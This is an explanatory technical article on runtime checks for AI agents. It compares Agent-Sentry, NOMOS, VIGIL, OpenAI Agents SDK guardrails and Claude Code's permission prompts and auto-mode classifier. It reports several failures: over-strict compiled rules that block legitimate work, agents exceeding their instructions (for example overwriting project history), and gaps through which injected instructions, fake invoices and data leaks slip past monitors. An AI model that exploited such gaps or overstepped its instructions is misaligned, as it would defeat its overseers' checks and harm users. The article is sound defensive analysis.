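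Agent-Sentry checks uncertain actions against an allowlist of values from earlier legitimate runs, such as known recipients and file names. It allows an action if the action's values are on the list and come from trusted sources. The list leaves out message texts and web addresses because they change too often. The new account number isn't on the list, so Agent-Sentry passes the payment to the judge.

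The judge receives the user's request, the proposed action, the origin of each argument and a short excerpt from each untrusted source. Its instructions are to allow a value that comes from ordinary content, such as the account line of a bill, and to block one that comes from a passage containing commands for the agent. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that this won't reliably stop a fake invoice that looks exactly like a real one.

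Another version, for operators with few recorded runs, uses 11 hand-written detectors instead of machine learning. One warns if the agent has never taken two particular actions in succession during a legitimate run, and another checks that every sensitive value appears in the user's request. A search through recorded runs finds combinations of detector results that occur only in legitimate actions or only in attacks. This version allows any action that matches no known combination, so a new form of attack could pass without reaching the judge.

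### Detection results

Sequeira and colleagues generated 5,380 recorded runs of seven agents, including 2,081 successful attacks, and replayed them through the system. They trained the scorer on four-fifths of the data at a time and tested it on the rest, keeping different wordings of the same task on the same side of the split.

| Check | Legitimate runs allowed | Attacks blocked | Actions sent to the judge | Estimated delay per run |
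|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, allowlist and judge | 96.4% | 96.8% | 3.1% | 0.073 s |
| Detectors, allowlist and judge | 89.3% | 95.3% | 31.0% | 0.74 s |
| Judge alone | 98.0% | 95.4% | 100% | 2.40 s |

The XGBoost version is about as accurate as the judge alone but calls the judge for only one action in 32. It wrongly blocks 3.6% of legitimate runs, compared with 2.0% for the judge alone, but stops slightly more attacks.

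Runs in this dataset average only two consequential actions, so the false-positive rate would matter more in a longer task. If false blocks were independent and equally likely at each action, a legitimate 40-action task would have about a 52% chance of at least one false block. A replay also can't show whether the agent would recover from a block, as most agents did in the FORGE tests.

The agent's model has to write the origin of every argument, which lengthens its output and likely adds time that the estimated delay excludes. This happens before the check begins, so a timer around the check would miss it.

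### The mean and the p99 of a layered check

The scorer and allowlist together take less than 10 ms per run, or 5 ms per action. If *f* is the time for these fast layers, *J* the mean time for a judge call and *q* the escalation rate, the mean time per action is

mean = f + qJ

With *q* = 0.031 and *J* = 1.2 s, the judge adds an average of 37 ms per action, or about 74 ms per run. The published 0.073 s seems to come from this multiplication rather than from timing complete runs. Including the fast layers gives a mean of up to about 84 ms.

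The mean says little about the slowest checks. Out of 1,000 actions, 969 finish within a few milliseconds and 31 wait for the judge. The p99 is the time that only the ten slowest actions exceed, and all ten are judge calls. So 21 of the 31 judge calls finish within the p99, which makes it roughly the 68th percentile of judge latency. For any escalation rate above 1%, and assuming that every judge call is slower than every fast check:

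percentile of judge latency = 1 − 0.01/q

Applying this to individual agents shows how much the result depends on the work they do:

| Agent and scorer | Escalation rate | Judge's contribution to the mean | Percentile of judge latency at the p99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, XGBoost | 1.0% | 12 ms | On the boundary |
| All seven, XGBoost | 3.1% | 37 ms | 68th |
| Shopping, XGBoost | 15.0% | 180 ms | 93rd |
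| All seven, detectors | 31.0% | 372 ms | 97th |
| GitHub, detectors | 53.2% | 638 ms | 98th |

In the last row, even the median check includes a judge call. Shopping and GitHub agents escalate more because their legitimate actions often use values from product listings or other people's posts.

The overall rate of 3.1% also depends on the mix of agents. Sequeira and colleagues describe their overall figures as simple averages across the seven agents, but the seven escalation rates average 4.3%. The 3.1% is probably the share of all actions that were escalated, which gives more weight to the banking agent, which had the most runs and the lowest rate. An operator should measure the rate for its own agents before relying on either figure.

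Sequeira and colleagues report only the judge's mean time, so we can't calculate the p99 in seconds. If judge times don't vary much, the 68th percentile will be close to the mean of 1.2 s. For the shopping agent, the p99 depends on the slowest judge calls and could be much longer.

A check with a high p99 can still be suitable. At an escalation rate of 3.1%, a 40-action task makes an average of 1.24 judge calls, which add 1.5 seconds to 160 seconds of model time. A team that required a p99 below 100 ms would reject this check, although it lengthens the task by less than 1%. The user would still notice an occasional pause, since 72% of such tasks would include at least one judge call if escalations were independent.

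### Ways to lower the p99

**Escalating less than 1% of actions** would reduce the p99 latency to that of a fast check. At *q* = 0.9%, the p99 would be a few milliseconds, but the p99.9 would still be the latency of a judge call. Meeting the earlier goal of keeping 99% of 100-action tasks free of slow checks would require escalating only about 0.01% of actions.

An operator can reduce escalation by moving the two thresholds closer together. Cutting it from 3.1% to 0.9% would require the scorer to decide about 70% of the cases it now finds uncertain. Sequeira and colleagues didn't tune the thresholds, which divide the probability range into thirds, so better settings may exist. The allowlist contributes little because it settles only 0.8% of actions in the XGBoost version.

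Without the judge, some runs get no decision. Among the runs that the scorer and allowlist could decide on their own, they allowed 93.7% of legitimate runs and blocked 96.3% of attacks. An operator would still have to block the remaining actions, allow them or ask a person. Asking a person would probably take much longer than using the judge.

**A faster judge** lowers both the mean and the p99. Agent-Sentry's judge works through four questions and then writes four lines of output, including a quote of any suspicious text. A bare verdict would take less time, perhaps close to the 0.15 s Llama Guard took in tests by Chen and colleagues, although the hardware and task were different. With a judge that fast, escalations would add only about 5 ms to the mean.

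The speedup could reduce accuracy. Sequeira and colleagues also tested their judge with a simpler prompt that left out the four questions and examples and told it not to be too suspicious. It then allowed 82.0% of legitimate runs and blocked 75.5% of attacks, down from 98.0% and 95.4%. With the same simple prompt, a model about a fifth of the size allowed 70.5% of legitimate runs and blocked 81.6% of attacks. These tests show that an operator who changes the judge or its prompt needs to measure accuracy again, though they don't isolate the effect of a shorter answer.

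**A separate latency target for escalated actions** suits a model judge for the same reason that it suits human approvals, though it doesn't make any check faster. A team could require a p99 of 10 ms for actions that the fast layers settle, allow the judge up to several seconds, and cap the escalation rate. If an attacker flooded the judge with ambiguous actions, the rate would hit the cap and alert the team.

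### Compiling a written policy into rules

Many companies already have a written policy for customer service, with sentences such as "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a compiler that turns such a document into rules in four steps:

1. It splits the document into clauses.
2. A language model matches each clause to a condition from a fixed list and to the tools that the condition should control. The compiler repeats this five times and later keeps only the rules that a majority of the attempts produced.
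3. A program checks whether each proposed rule can work, and repairs or rejects the ones that can't.
4. The compiler writes out the remaining rules, each with the sentence it came from.

The example sentence becomes a rule that blocks the tool `update_reservation_flights` whenever the cabin is basic economy. The compiler automates the choice of rules, but the model can't invent conditions or write code. People have to prepare the list of conditions and the code that tests each one, including 34 conditions for the three customer-service domains that Yu and colleagues used.

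Step 3 needs a program because the model often proposes rules that can't work. The program repaired or rejected 37% of the 79 rules proposed for an airline and 13% of the 53 proposed for a shop. One shop policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that look customers up to authenticate them, so no conversation could have got past it. For the airline, the model required customers to confirm even read-only actions, such as checking a flight's status.

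The program finds such faults by comparing lists of names. One table lists the tools that can satisfy each condition, and another lists the arguments that each condition reads. If a rule blocks the only tools that could satisfy its own condition, the program removes those tools from the rule. It checks rules one at a time, so it can miss a deadlock between two rules that each block the tool the other needs.

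Yu and colleagues measured how much the program matters by switching its checks off in a separate compilation. Without the checks, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 shop rules couldn't function, whereas every rule the compiler produced with them could.

A rule can also run without errors and still be wrong. One telecom policy requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment. The compiler produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time they make sense. NOMOS can detect this by replaying old conversations against the new rules. In conversations where the agent had completed its task, this rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. NOMOS flags any rule that refuses at least 90% of a tool's calls in such conversations, and a person can then correct it.

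### Three microseconds or a model call

Once the rules are in place, a NOMOS check looks up facts about the session and tests the conditions that apply to the requested tool. The facts come only from tool results and the user's messages, so if an injected instruction makes the agent claim that the user approved a transfer, the claim doesn't affect the check.

Decisions took 3 microseconds on average over 1,801 replayed calls. This is close to the timings for Cedar and Microsoft's engine and, like them, covers only the decision itself. Yu and colleagues give no percentiles.

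They compared NOMOS with a model verifier that reads the whole conversation before each action that changes data. They built the verifier themselves, following the published design of a system called PolicyGuard, so the results may not match those of the original. Both checks ran on 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench, with five attempts at each:

| Check | Model calls while the agent worked | Mean time per conversation | Attempts that succeeded | Tasks that succeeded all five times |
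|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.1 s | 39.2% | 20.0% |
| NOMOS | 0 | 21.3 s | 47.6% | 32.0% |
| Model verifier | 347 | 37.1 s | 47.2% | 38.0% |

Neither difference in success between NOMOS and the verifier is statistically significant, but 50 tasks are too few to show that the two are equally good. On the stricter measure in the last column, the data are compatible with anything from a 6-point advantage for NOMOS to an 18-point advantage for the verifier. Replacing the verifier's model with a local one cut its score on that measure to 16%, significantly lower than NOMOS's score.

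The 347 calls average about 1.4 per conversation. If they account for the whole 15.8-second difference between the two checks, each call took about 11 seconds, far longer than a call to Agent-Sentry's judge. This may be partly because the verifier processes the entire conversation, while Agent-Sentry's judge is given only short excerpts.

NOMOS adds 1.2 seconds per conversation even though its decisions take microseconds. It refused 226 actions over 250 conversations, and the delay probably comes from the extra steps the agent usually had to take after each refusal. The FORGE tests showed the same effect.

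Compiling the airline policy took 40 model calls, about as many as the verifier makes in 29 conversations. A company that handles thousands of conversations under one version of its policy would make far fewer model calls with NOMOS than with the verifier. If the policy changes, the company has to compile it again, but no customer has to wait for this.

NOMOS greatly reduced rule violations, which Yu and colleagues counted by replaying the conversations against a separate set of hand-written rules. Among airline actions that changed data, the share that broke a rule fell from 66.3% without a check to 2.6% with NOMOS. In the shop, it fell from 30.8% to 6.9%.

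Airline task success is weaker evidence that the rules don't block legitimate work. When Yu and colleagues repeated the airline test with Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the success rate rose from 22.8% to 46.8%, but NOMOS allowed only 28 changes to data in 250 conversations. At least 89 of the 117 successful conversations therefore changed nothing. Many of these tasks reward the agent for refusing an improper request, so an agent can still score well when the check blocks too much.

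### VIGIL: compiling rules while the agent runs

NOMOS can compile in advance because it knows the agent's tools. An agent that uses third-party skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts, may face requirements that make sense only once the run has begun. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driving system that analyses dashcam video. The skill's instructions require the agent to validate any intermediate result that needs validation before another step uses it, but which result and which step these are depends on the run.

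VIGIL first converts the agent's tool calls into a list of events with named arguments. Claude Opus 4.6 then drafts a formal policy using only actions, argument names and values from the run. In the dashcam example, the policy requires the agent to validate the camera-motion estimate before the step that uses it. VIGIL checks each statement in the policy against the recorded events using Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. If the agent skipped the validation, the conditions contradict the record, and VIGIL identifies the step to block.

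Like NOMOS, VIGIL makes each decision without a model call, but its policies are harder to reuse. They may refer to a file or action that appears in only one run, whereas NOMOS policies refer to tools that stay the same across conversations. An operator could save the compiled VIGIL policy for similar runs, but a new run with different names might need another model call. Making that call while an action waited would take far longer than a lookup in NOMOS.

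The solver's work also grows with the run, because requiring one step to come before another gives each event a condition that refers to all earlier events. If VIGIL rebuilt every condition at each action, the total work would grow with the cube of the run's length, as in the calculation for FORGE's graph. A careful implementation could avoid most of this work by testing only the conditions that the new action affects.

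On 152 real agent runs with known outcomes, VIGIL detected 95.8% of the runs that broke a requirement, and 89.6% of the runs it flagged were real violations. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 15.8 points above that of the best alternative Li and colleagues tested. About one alarm in ten was false, which could matter to an operator who blocks actions automatically. VIGIL reports any clause it can't express in terms of the run, so the operator learns which parts of the policy VIGIL isn't enforcing.

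### What the faster checks get wrong

Compiled rules can cover less than the policy does. NOMOS extracted candidate rules from only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the shop policy. More than half of the shop's remaining violations involved two requirements that never became rules, one about where refunds may go and one about exchanging an item for itself. The engine allows such violations without warning. A model verifier that reads the full policy is slower but could catch them.

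Other rules block actions that the policy permits. The airline forbids changes to basic economy flights but lets customers upgrade their cabin if the flights stay the same. The compiled rule blocks the tool that makes both kinds of change, so it also refuses permitted upgrades. Yu and colleagues made the same mistake in their hand-written rules, so comparing the two sets couldn't reveal it. They found it by having a model review the refusals and then checking the model's objections against the records.

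A compiled rule may also capture only part of the policy sentence it came from. One policy that Yu and colleagues wrote for a travel agent allows a calendar event only if the user requested its title and participants. The compiled rule checks only whether the user has asked for any change at all. In one test, the user had asked the agent to send an email, so the rule let the agent follow an attacker's instructions to create a calendar event.

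Some rules block legitimate actions even though they follow the policy closely. NOMOS requires a new confirmation for every attempted change. In one airline conversation, a customer approved a booking, but the first attempt failed because of a formatting error. NOMOS blocked the second attempt because the first had used up the approval. The agent could have asked the customer to confirm again, but it apologised and transferred them to a person.

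Scorers have a different weakness. They learn from past behaviour, so they can be less accurate on requests unlike those they were trained on. Sequeira and colleagues trained Agent-Sentry on their own dataset, then tested it on the original hand-written tasks for the same seven agents. The share of legitimate runs it allowed fell from 96.4% to 64.4%, and the share of attacks it blocked fell from 96.8% to 90.9%. The hand-written requests leave more details to files and messages, as in "pay the bill in `bills.txt`", so more legitimate actions look like attacks. The test included only 126 legitimate runs, but a drop of 32 points is too large to be explained by the small sample.

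A company could see a similar drop after adding a tool or changing how people use the agent. Sequeira and colleagues recommend periodically updating the system with new runs. They expect unfamiliar actions to reach the judge rather than be misclassified unnoticed. In this test, though, Agent-Sentry blocked more than a third of legitimate runs, so either the scorer misclassified runs with high confidence or the judge didn't correct its errors.

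The clearest example of what a model call can add is an AgentDojo banking task in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill from a file. NOMOS refuses the payment even when the file is genuine, because its policy allows payments only to recipients whom the user has named or who appear in the transaction history. It blocks payments to an attacker's account for the same reason. Agent-Sentry's judge has instructions to allow a payment the user has asked for if the account number comes from an ordinary line in the bill. The agent can then pay genuine bills, but a convincing fake could also get through.

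How much this matters depends on how often the agent acts on things it has only read about. Yu and colleagues measured the effect on all four AgentDojo agents:

| Agent | Tasks completed without NOMOS | Tasks completed with NOMOS | Successful attacks without NOMOS | Successful attacks with NOMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 75.0% | 70.0% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Banking | 79.2% | 70.8% | 46.5% | 0% |
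| Workspace | 87.5% | 65.0% | 7.3% | 0% |
| Slack | 90.5% | 14.3% | 70.5% | 0% |

The columns for completed tasks come from runs without attacks. Slack users routinely ask the agent to find an article or channel and then act on it, so the rules that stop attacks also stop most legitimate work. Without special training on the hand-written Slack tasks, Agent-Sentry allowed 63.2% of legitimate runs and blocked 90.0% of attacks. The comparison is rough because Sequeira and colleagues replayed recorded runs while Yu and colleagues tested live agents, but the balance between blocked work and blocked attacks clearly differs.

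A model judge can be less accurate than hand-written rules. Yu and colleagues tested their rules by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 160 actions. On the clauses that the rules covered, the model and the rules disagreed 77 times. The records showed that the model was wrong in 30 of those cases and that the rules were wrong in only three. For example, the model ruled that customers who had booked 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour deadline for cancelling. Another 43 disagreements were about how to read the policy, mainly whether one "yes" from a customer covers several changes.

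Rules are better for checking dates, amounts and account status, while a language-model judge is more useful when the decision depends on what a request or document means. An operator could use NOMOS to check the factual conditions and send actions on newly discovered targets to a judge. This might add few model calls for a banking agent, but a Slack agent acts on such targets so often that its p99 latency, and perhaps even its median, would be the latency of a judge call.

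## OpenAI's Agents SDK: running the check alongside the agent

A slow check delays an agent only if the agent has to wait for it. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, an open-source framework for building agents in Python or JavaScript, one kind of check starts when the agent does and runs in parallel by default. This hides the check's latency, but the agent may act before the result arrives.

### What the guardrails inspect

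OpenAI calls the SDK's automatic checks guardrails. Each is a function the developer writes, and it can do anything from searching for a forbidden string to asking a second model for a verdict. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the documentation for the JavaScript version, describes input, output and tool guardrails. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a more general guide, also covers approvals.

| Check | What it inspects | When it runs | Can it stop an action? |
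|---|---|---|---|
| Input guardrail | The user's opening message | Alongside the agent by default, or before it | Reliably only if it runs first |
| Tool guardrail, before the call | The tool's arguments | Before each call | Yes |
| Tool guardrail, after the call | The tool's result | After each call | Not that action, but it can withhold the result |
| Output guardrail | The final answer | After the agent has produced it | No |
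| Approval | A proposed tool call | Before the call, while the run pauses | Yes |

Only the input guardrail can run in parallel with the agent. It isn't strictly an action check, because no action exists yet when it starts. It runs only for the first agent in a chain, so if that agent passes work to a second one, the second agent's input guardrails never run. The input guardrail also won't examine files the agent opens later, even if they contain hidden instructions.

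Tool guardrails do check actions, and the action waits until they finish. One of OpenAI's examples searches a tool's arguments for `sk-`, the start of many secret keys, and rejects the call if it finds it. A string search like this should take microseconds.

However, tool guardrails cover only function tools, which the developer defines in code. They don't cover tools that OpenAI hosts or the SDK's built-in tools for running shell commands, editing files and operating a computer. If a coding agent uses the built-in shell tool to run `rm -rf build`, no tool guardrail will check the command. For shell commands, OpenAI recommends approvals instead. Either a person or a program can grant or refuse an approval, so a developer can use approvals to check shell commands automatically.

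### Checking the defaults

The SDK changes often. OpenAI (2026) released version 0.26.0 of the Python package on 24 November, about 20 months after the first version. But the default for input guardrails seems to have been stable this year. Both the JavaScript and the Python documentation list parallel as the default, and Arcjet, a security company, found the same when it reviewed the documentation in September 2026. OpenAI's *Release process/changelog* lists no breaking change to the default up to version 0.13.0. The general guide doesn't state the default, but its example of a blocking guardrail sets `runInParallel: false`, which would be unnecessary if blocking were the default. Setting the mode explicitly is still worthwhile, since it takes one line and protects developers if the default changes.

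OpenAI has changed what happens after a guardrail trips. NewReleases' *pypi openai-agents 0.8.0*, a copy of the release notes from February 2026, lists a fix that cancels the model's work when a parallel input guardrail trips. Before that, the model could apparently keep running. NewReleases' *pypi openai-agents 0.14.1*, from April, lists a fix for a related fault in streaming mode, where tools could still run after the guardrail had tripped. Teams on older versions may have less protection than the current documentation implies, and even with both fixes, a tool can still run before the guardrail reaches a verdict.

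The example in OpenAI's JavaScript documentation is meant to stop customers from using a support agent for maths homework, but its condition is reversed, so it lets homework requests through and blocks all others. The general guide has the correct condition. In both versions, if the second model finishes without a result, the guardrail doesn't trip and the request goes ahead.

### What the overlap saves

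OpenAI recommends parallel guardrails when low latency matters more than avoiding wasted work, and blocking ones when starting the agent would be too costly or risky. OpenAI gives no timings, so the figures below are illustrative.

Suppose a customer asks a shop's support agent about delivery times. An input guardrail takes 800 ms to check whether the message is abusive, and the model takes 3 seconds to write its answer.

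blocking: 0.8 + 3 = 3.8 s

parallel: max(0.8, 3) = 3 s

In parallel mode, the check adds no time to the wait, which is 21% shorter than if the check ran first. In general, the time saved is the guardrail's running time or the agent's, whichever is shorter. If the guardrail took 5 seconds, the customer would wait 5 seconds instead of 8.

Parallel mode wastes model time on messages that the guardrail rejects. If the guardrail rejects 20 of 1,000 messages, the waste is at most 16 seconds, as long as the SDK cancels the model when the guardrail trips. Blocking mode would make the other 980 customers wait a total of 784 extra seconds. For an agent that only answers questions, parallel mode is clearly the better choice.

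The case for parallel mode is much weaker for an agent that performs long tasks, because the agent has many chances to do damage and saves almost no time. An input guardrail checks the input once per run, not once per action, so on the 40-action task in the worked budget, parallel mode would save 0.8 seconds out of about 161, or 0.5%.

### A refund that arrives before the verdict

Now suppose the customer makes up a story to get a refund. The guardrail still takes 800 ms, but the model needs only 500 ms to request the refund tool, which takes 100 ms to run.

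| Time | Agent | Guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The model starts reading the message | The check starts |
| 500 ms | The model requests the refund, and the tool starts | Still running |
| 600 ms | The payment service confirms the refund | Still running |
| 800 ms | The SDK stops the run | Reports fraud |

The shop loses the money even though the guardrail gives the right answer. OpenAI warns that the model may already have run tools when a parallel guardrail trips. A slower refund tool wouldn't necessarily help. If the payment took 400 ms, the SDK would stop the run before the payment finished, but the payment service would already have the request and could still complete it.

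This failure is easy to miss in testing. If the model usually takes 3 seconds to request its first action, an 800 ms guardrail will finish first nearly every time. But if one guardrail check in 200 stalls for longer than 3 seconds, about one fraudulent request in 200 gets through. Switching to a faster model could also let actions through, even with the same guardrail.

The check can safely run while the model is generating text, because the text has no effect until the software uses it to run a tool or shows it to someone. If the check finds a problem, the software can discard the text and waste only the computation that produced it. Running the check during an irreversible action is unsafe because the action may take effect before the check finishes.

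Some effects are less obvious than a refund. For example, an agent could send a customer's address to an outside server by including it in a web search. Displaying text is also an effect. By default, OpenAI's separate library for filtering a model's inputs and outputs shows the user nothing until every check has finished. Developers can turn on streaming, which displays the answer while the output checks run, but forbidden content may then appear briefly.

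### Starting the check early and holding the action

A developer can keep most of the saving by starting the guardrail with the agent but making any consequential action wait for the verdict. If the guardrail takes *g* seconds and the model requests the action after *t* seconds of work, the action can start at these times:

| Design | Earliest start | Refund, *t* = 0.5 s | Slower request, *t* = 3 s |
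|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | *g* + *t* | 1.3 s | 3.8 s |
| Parallel | *t* | 0.5 s, before the verdict | 3 s |
| Parallel, with the action held | max(*g*, *t*) | 0.8 s | 3 s |

If the action is held, the refund waits 300 ms and the slower request doesn't wait. OpenAI documents only the first two designs as modes for input guardrails. A developer could build the third by giving the refund tool a tool guardrail that waits for the input guardrail's verdict. Unlike the ordinary parallel mode, this design would comply with AARM's ban on hooks that let a tool start before the evaluation ends.

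An early verdict covers only what was known at the time. Even if a customer's message is honest, the agent could request a refund of $1,200 instead of $120. The refund tool therefore also needs a check on its arguments, which can't start until the model has written them. A policy engine can evaluate a limit on the amount in microseconds, so this check can run just before the action. The slower judgement about the message can overlap with the model's work.

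The same approach could work later in a task. As with the scan for personal data under AARM's R2, a second model could check a file returned by a tool for hidden instructions while the agent's model reads it and writes its next request, as long as the next action waits for the result. If the scan found an attack, the software would have to discard both the file and the request. The SDK's own tool guardrails can't run alongside the model in this way, because they may replace a tool's result and so have to finish before the model reads it. The AWS Security Blog describes hooks for an agent framework called Strands Agents that check user messages, tool arguments and tool results, and such scans could start at those points.

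Checks can also run in parallel with each other instead of with the agent. NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* recommends this for independent checks that spend their time waiting for outside services. If three such checks take 300, 500 and 800 ms, running them together takes 800 ms instead of 1,600 ms, and the agent can still wait for all of them. NVIDIA warns that checks which alter the input can give wrong results when run in parallel. For example, if one check masks personal data while another reads the message, the second might read the masked or the unmasked version.

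For agents that do security testing, OpenAI recommends holding every sensitive tool call until a separate reviewer has compared its target, arguments and timing with the written scope of the job. The reviewer should receive the exact action and only the context needed to judge it. This probably makes the review faster as well as more focused, since a reviewing model has less to read. OpenAI also warns that agents built with the SDK don't inherit Codex's Auto-review feature, so developers have to add their own reviewer.

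### Staging changes until the verdict

Holding an action makes the agent wait. With staging, the agent makes its change where it has no outside effect, and other software releases it after the check. In the refund example, the tool could record a pending refund at 500 ms and let the agent continue. After the verdict at 800 ms, a separate program would pay the refund or delete it.

Strands Agents documents a partial example, in which a bank's agent emails account summaries to customers:

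1. The agent looks up a customer's account and drafts an email containing the full account number and a balance of $45,234.56.
2. A check on the draft finds both and tells the model to mask the number and round the amount.
3. The model rewrites the draft with only the last four digits and a balance of about $45,000.
4. The agent calls the tool that sends the email. Two further checks search the call for passwords and internal data, then let it through.

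The agent can correct the mistake because nothing has left the bank, although each correction takes another model turn. But the agent writes a draft only because its prompt tells it to. If it skipped the draft and put the full account number in the call, the final checks as described wouldn't catch it, since they look for other things. The sending tool would be safer if it accepted only drafts that had passed the check.

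An agent can work on a copy of the files. OpenAI's SDK includes sandbox agents, which can edit files and run commands in a separate container. OpenAI presents them as a way to handle long tasks, but a developer could also use one to stage changes, copying them to the real repository only after a check approves them. Running `rm -rf build` there would delete only the copy. A container doesn't help with emails or payments, which take effect outside it as soon as the agent sends them.

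If the check rejects a staged change, the software has to discard any further work the agent has built on it too. The agent may also tell the customer that the refund is on its way, so the software would need to hold that message along with the refund.

### Reviewing actions afterwards

The last way to remove a check's latency is to run it after the action. *How do you stop an agent before it acts?*, a guide from Akka, which sells software for running agents, divides checks by their purpose. A check that must prevent something holds the action, while one that only provides evidence that a company applied a policy can run on the log later. In Akka's product, a company's compliance staff choose the mode for each check, so engineers don't have to change the application when the policy changes.

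Akka's rule leaves out reversibility, which determines how useful a late verdict is. If an agent puts the wrong label on a support ticket, a reviewer can easily correct it the next day. Once an agent has emailed the customer list to an outsider, a reviewer can only report the leak. Many actions fall in between. For example, a shop can try to recover a mistaken refund, but the customer may refuse to pay it back.

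An action also becomes harder to undo as others build on it. An agent that acts every 4 seconds takes 150 more actions in the ten minutes before a review. If an early edit to a price list was wrong, the shop may already have sent quotes based on it, and restoring the old file won't withdraw those quotes. A team that relies on later review therefore needs a time limit on the review and a tested way to undo the action.

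## Claude Code's permission prompts: when people stop waiting for the check

The checks described so far take between a few microseconds and several seconds. A person needs seconds to answer even a simple permission prompt, and the agent may wait an hour if that person is at lunch. Claude Code relied on these prompts by default until August 2026. Anthropic's figures show that many users approved prompts without reading them or turned them off, but they don't show whether waiting was the reason.

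### Asking before risky actions

In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. If the agent requests `rm -rf build`, the command doesn't run until the user answers. The user can write an allow rule that lets matching commands run without a prompt. A rule can cover a single command, such as `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, or every shell command.

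A user who wants no prompts can start Claude Code with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, Claude Code then shows a warning and asks the user to accept responsibility for whatever the agent does without checks. Once the user has accepted, later sessions skip the warning. Anthropic recommends this bypass mode only in isolated environments, such as a container without internet access.

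Even in bypass mode, Claude Code asks the user before running a deletion that it recognises as targeting a critical location, such as the user's home directory. In the terminal, the user has two minutes to respond before Claude Code denies the command, so an unattended agent waits two minutes rather than until the user returns. After three unanswered prompts, Claude Code denies such commands immediately. Users can turn off these prompts too, with the `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS` setting.

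### How users respond to the prompts

Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a figure of 97%. Anthropic doesn't state the number of prompts or the period behind either figure. Careful users would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

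In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, Anthropic's model-based alternative to prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

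The testers had no files of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers working on real projects. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the testers who saw it late may have differed from those who saw it early. Still, even if the 13.6% refusal rate tripled, most of the dangerous commands would be approved.

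A user who approves everything without reading makes the check useless but doesn't bypass it. Many users do bypass it:

| Way of avoiding prompts | Share | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Full automatic approval, users with fewer than 50 sessions | About 20% of sessions | Late 2025 to early 2026 |
| Full automatic approval, users who have reached 750 sessions | Over 40% of sessions | Late 2025 to early 2026 |
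| Starting in bypass mode | 25% of interactive sessions | Published August 2026 |
| Ever using bypass mode or choosing "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% of users | Published August 2026 |
| Writing an allow rule for shell commands | 49.5% of active command-line users | June 2026 |

Many allow rules are so broad that they permit almost any command. Some, for instance, approve everything that runs through Python. The share of users with an allow rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

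The first two rows come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers all interactive use of Claude Code by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anthropic interprets the rise as trust building gradually, but adds that some users may have needed time to change the default settings. Selection could also explain part of the rise. Anyone who reached 750 sessions by the study's publication in February 2026 must have averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start.

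Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. People with around 10 sessions interrupt it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Some users have probably switched from approving actions in advance to watching the agent work, which comes too late to prevent irreversible actions.

### Auto mode: a model answers the prompt

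Auto mode replaces most prompts with a second language model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. Anthropic first released it as a research preview, then made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. By November, it was the default on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Claude Code decides on each action in this order:

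1. It applies the user's own rules. It suspends broad allow rules, such as one for all shell commands, because they would let dangerous actions skip the classifier.
2. It allows actions that only read data and edits to files inside the project. Some sensitive files, such as the scripts that run when a terminal opens, are exceptions.
3. It sends almost everything else to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project.

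The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes tool results, which might contain an attacker's instructions.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model writes a single token, "yes" to block or "no" to allow, under instructions to block when in doubt. If the token is "no", the action runs. If it is "yes", the model receives the same input again, with instructions to reason before deciding. The system can reuse most of its processing of that input, so most of the extra time is spent writing out the reasoning.

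Anthropic published error rates for the first stage alone and for both stages together:

| What Anthropic measured | Number of actions | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong blocks in real use by Anthropic's staff | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missed cases of the agent exceeding its instructions | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Missed attempts to leak data, created for the test | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

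The second stage reduces wrong blocks. If errors were independent, a task with 40 classified actions would have a 97% chance of at least one wrong block under the first stage alone, compared with 15% under both. But adding the second stage also lets more dangerous actions through. It reviews only actions that the first stage would block, so it can release some of them but can't catch anything the first stage missed.

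The 17% comes from about nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement on bypass mode, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

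When the classifier wrongly blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually tries another approach, so the task can continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission. If the classifier returns no verdict, Claude Code blocks the action.

### What auto mode costs in time and tokens

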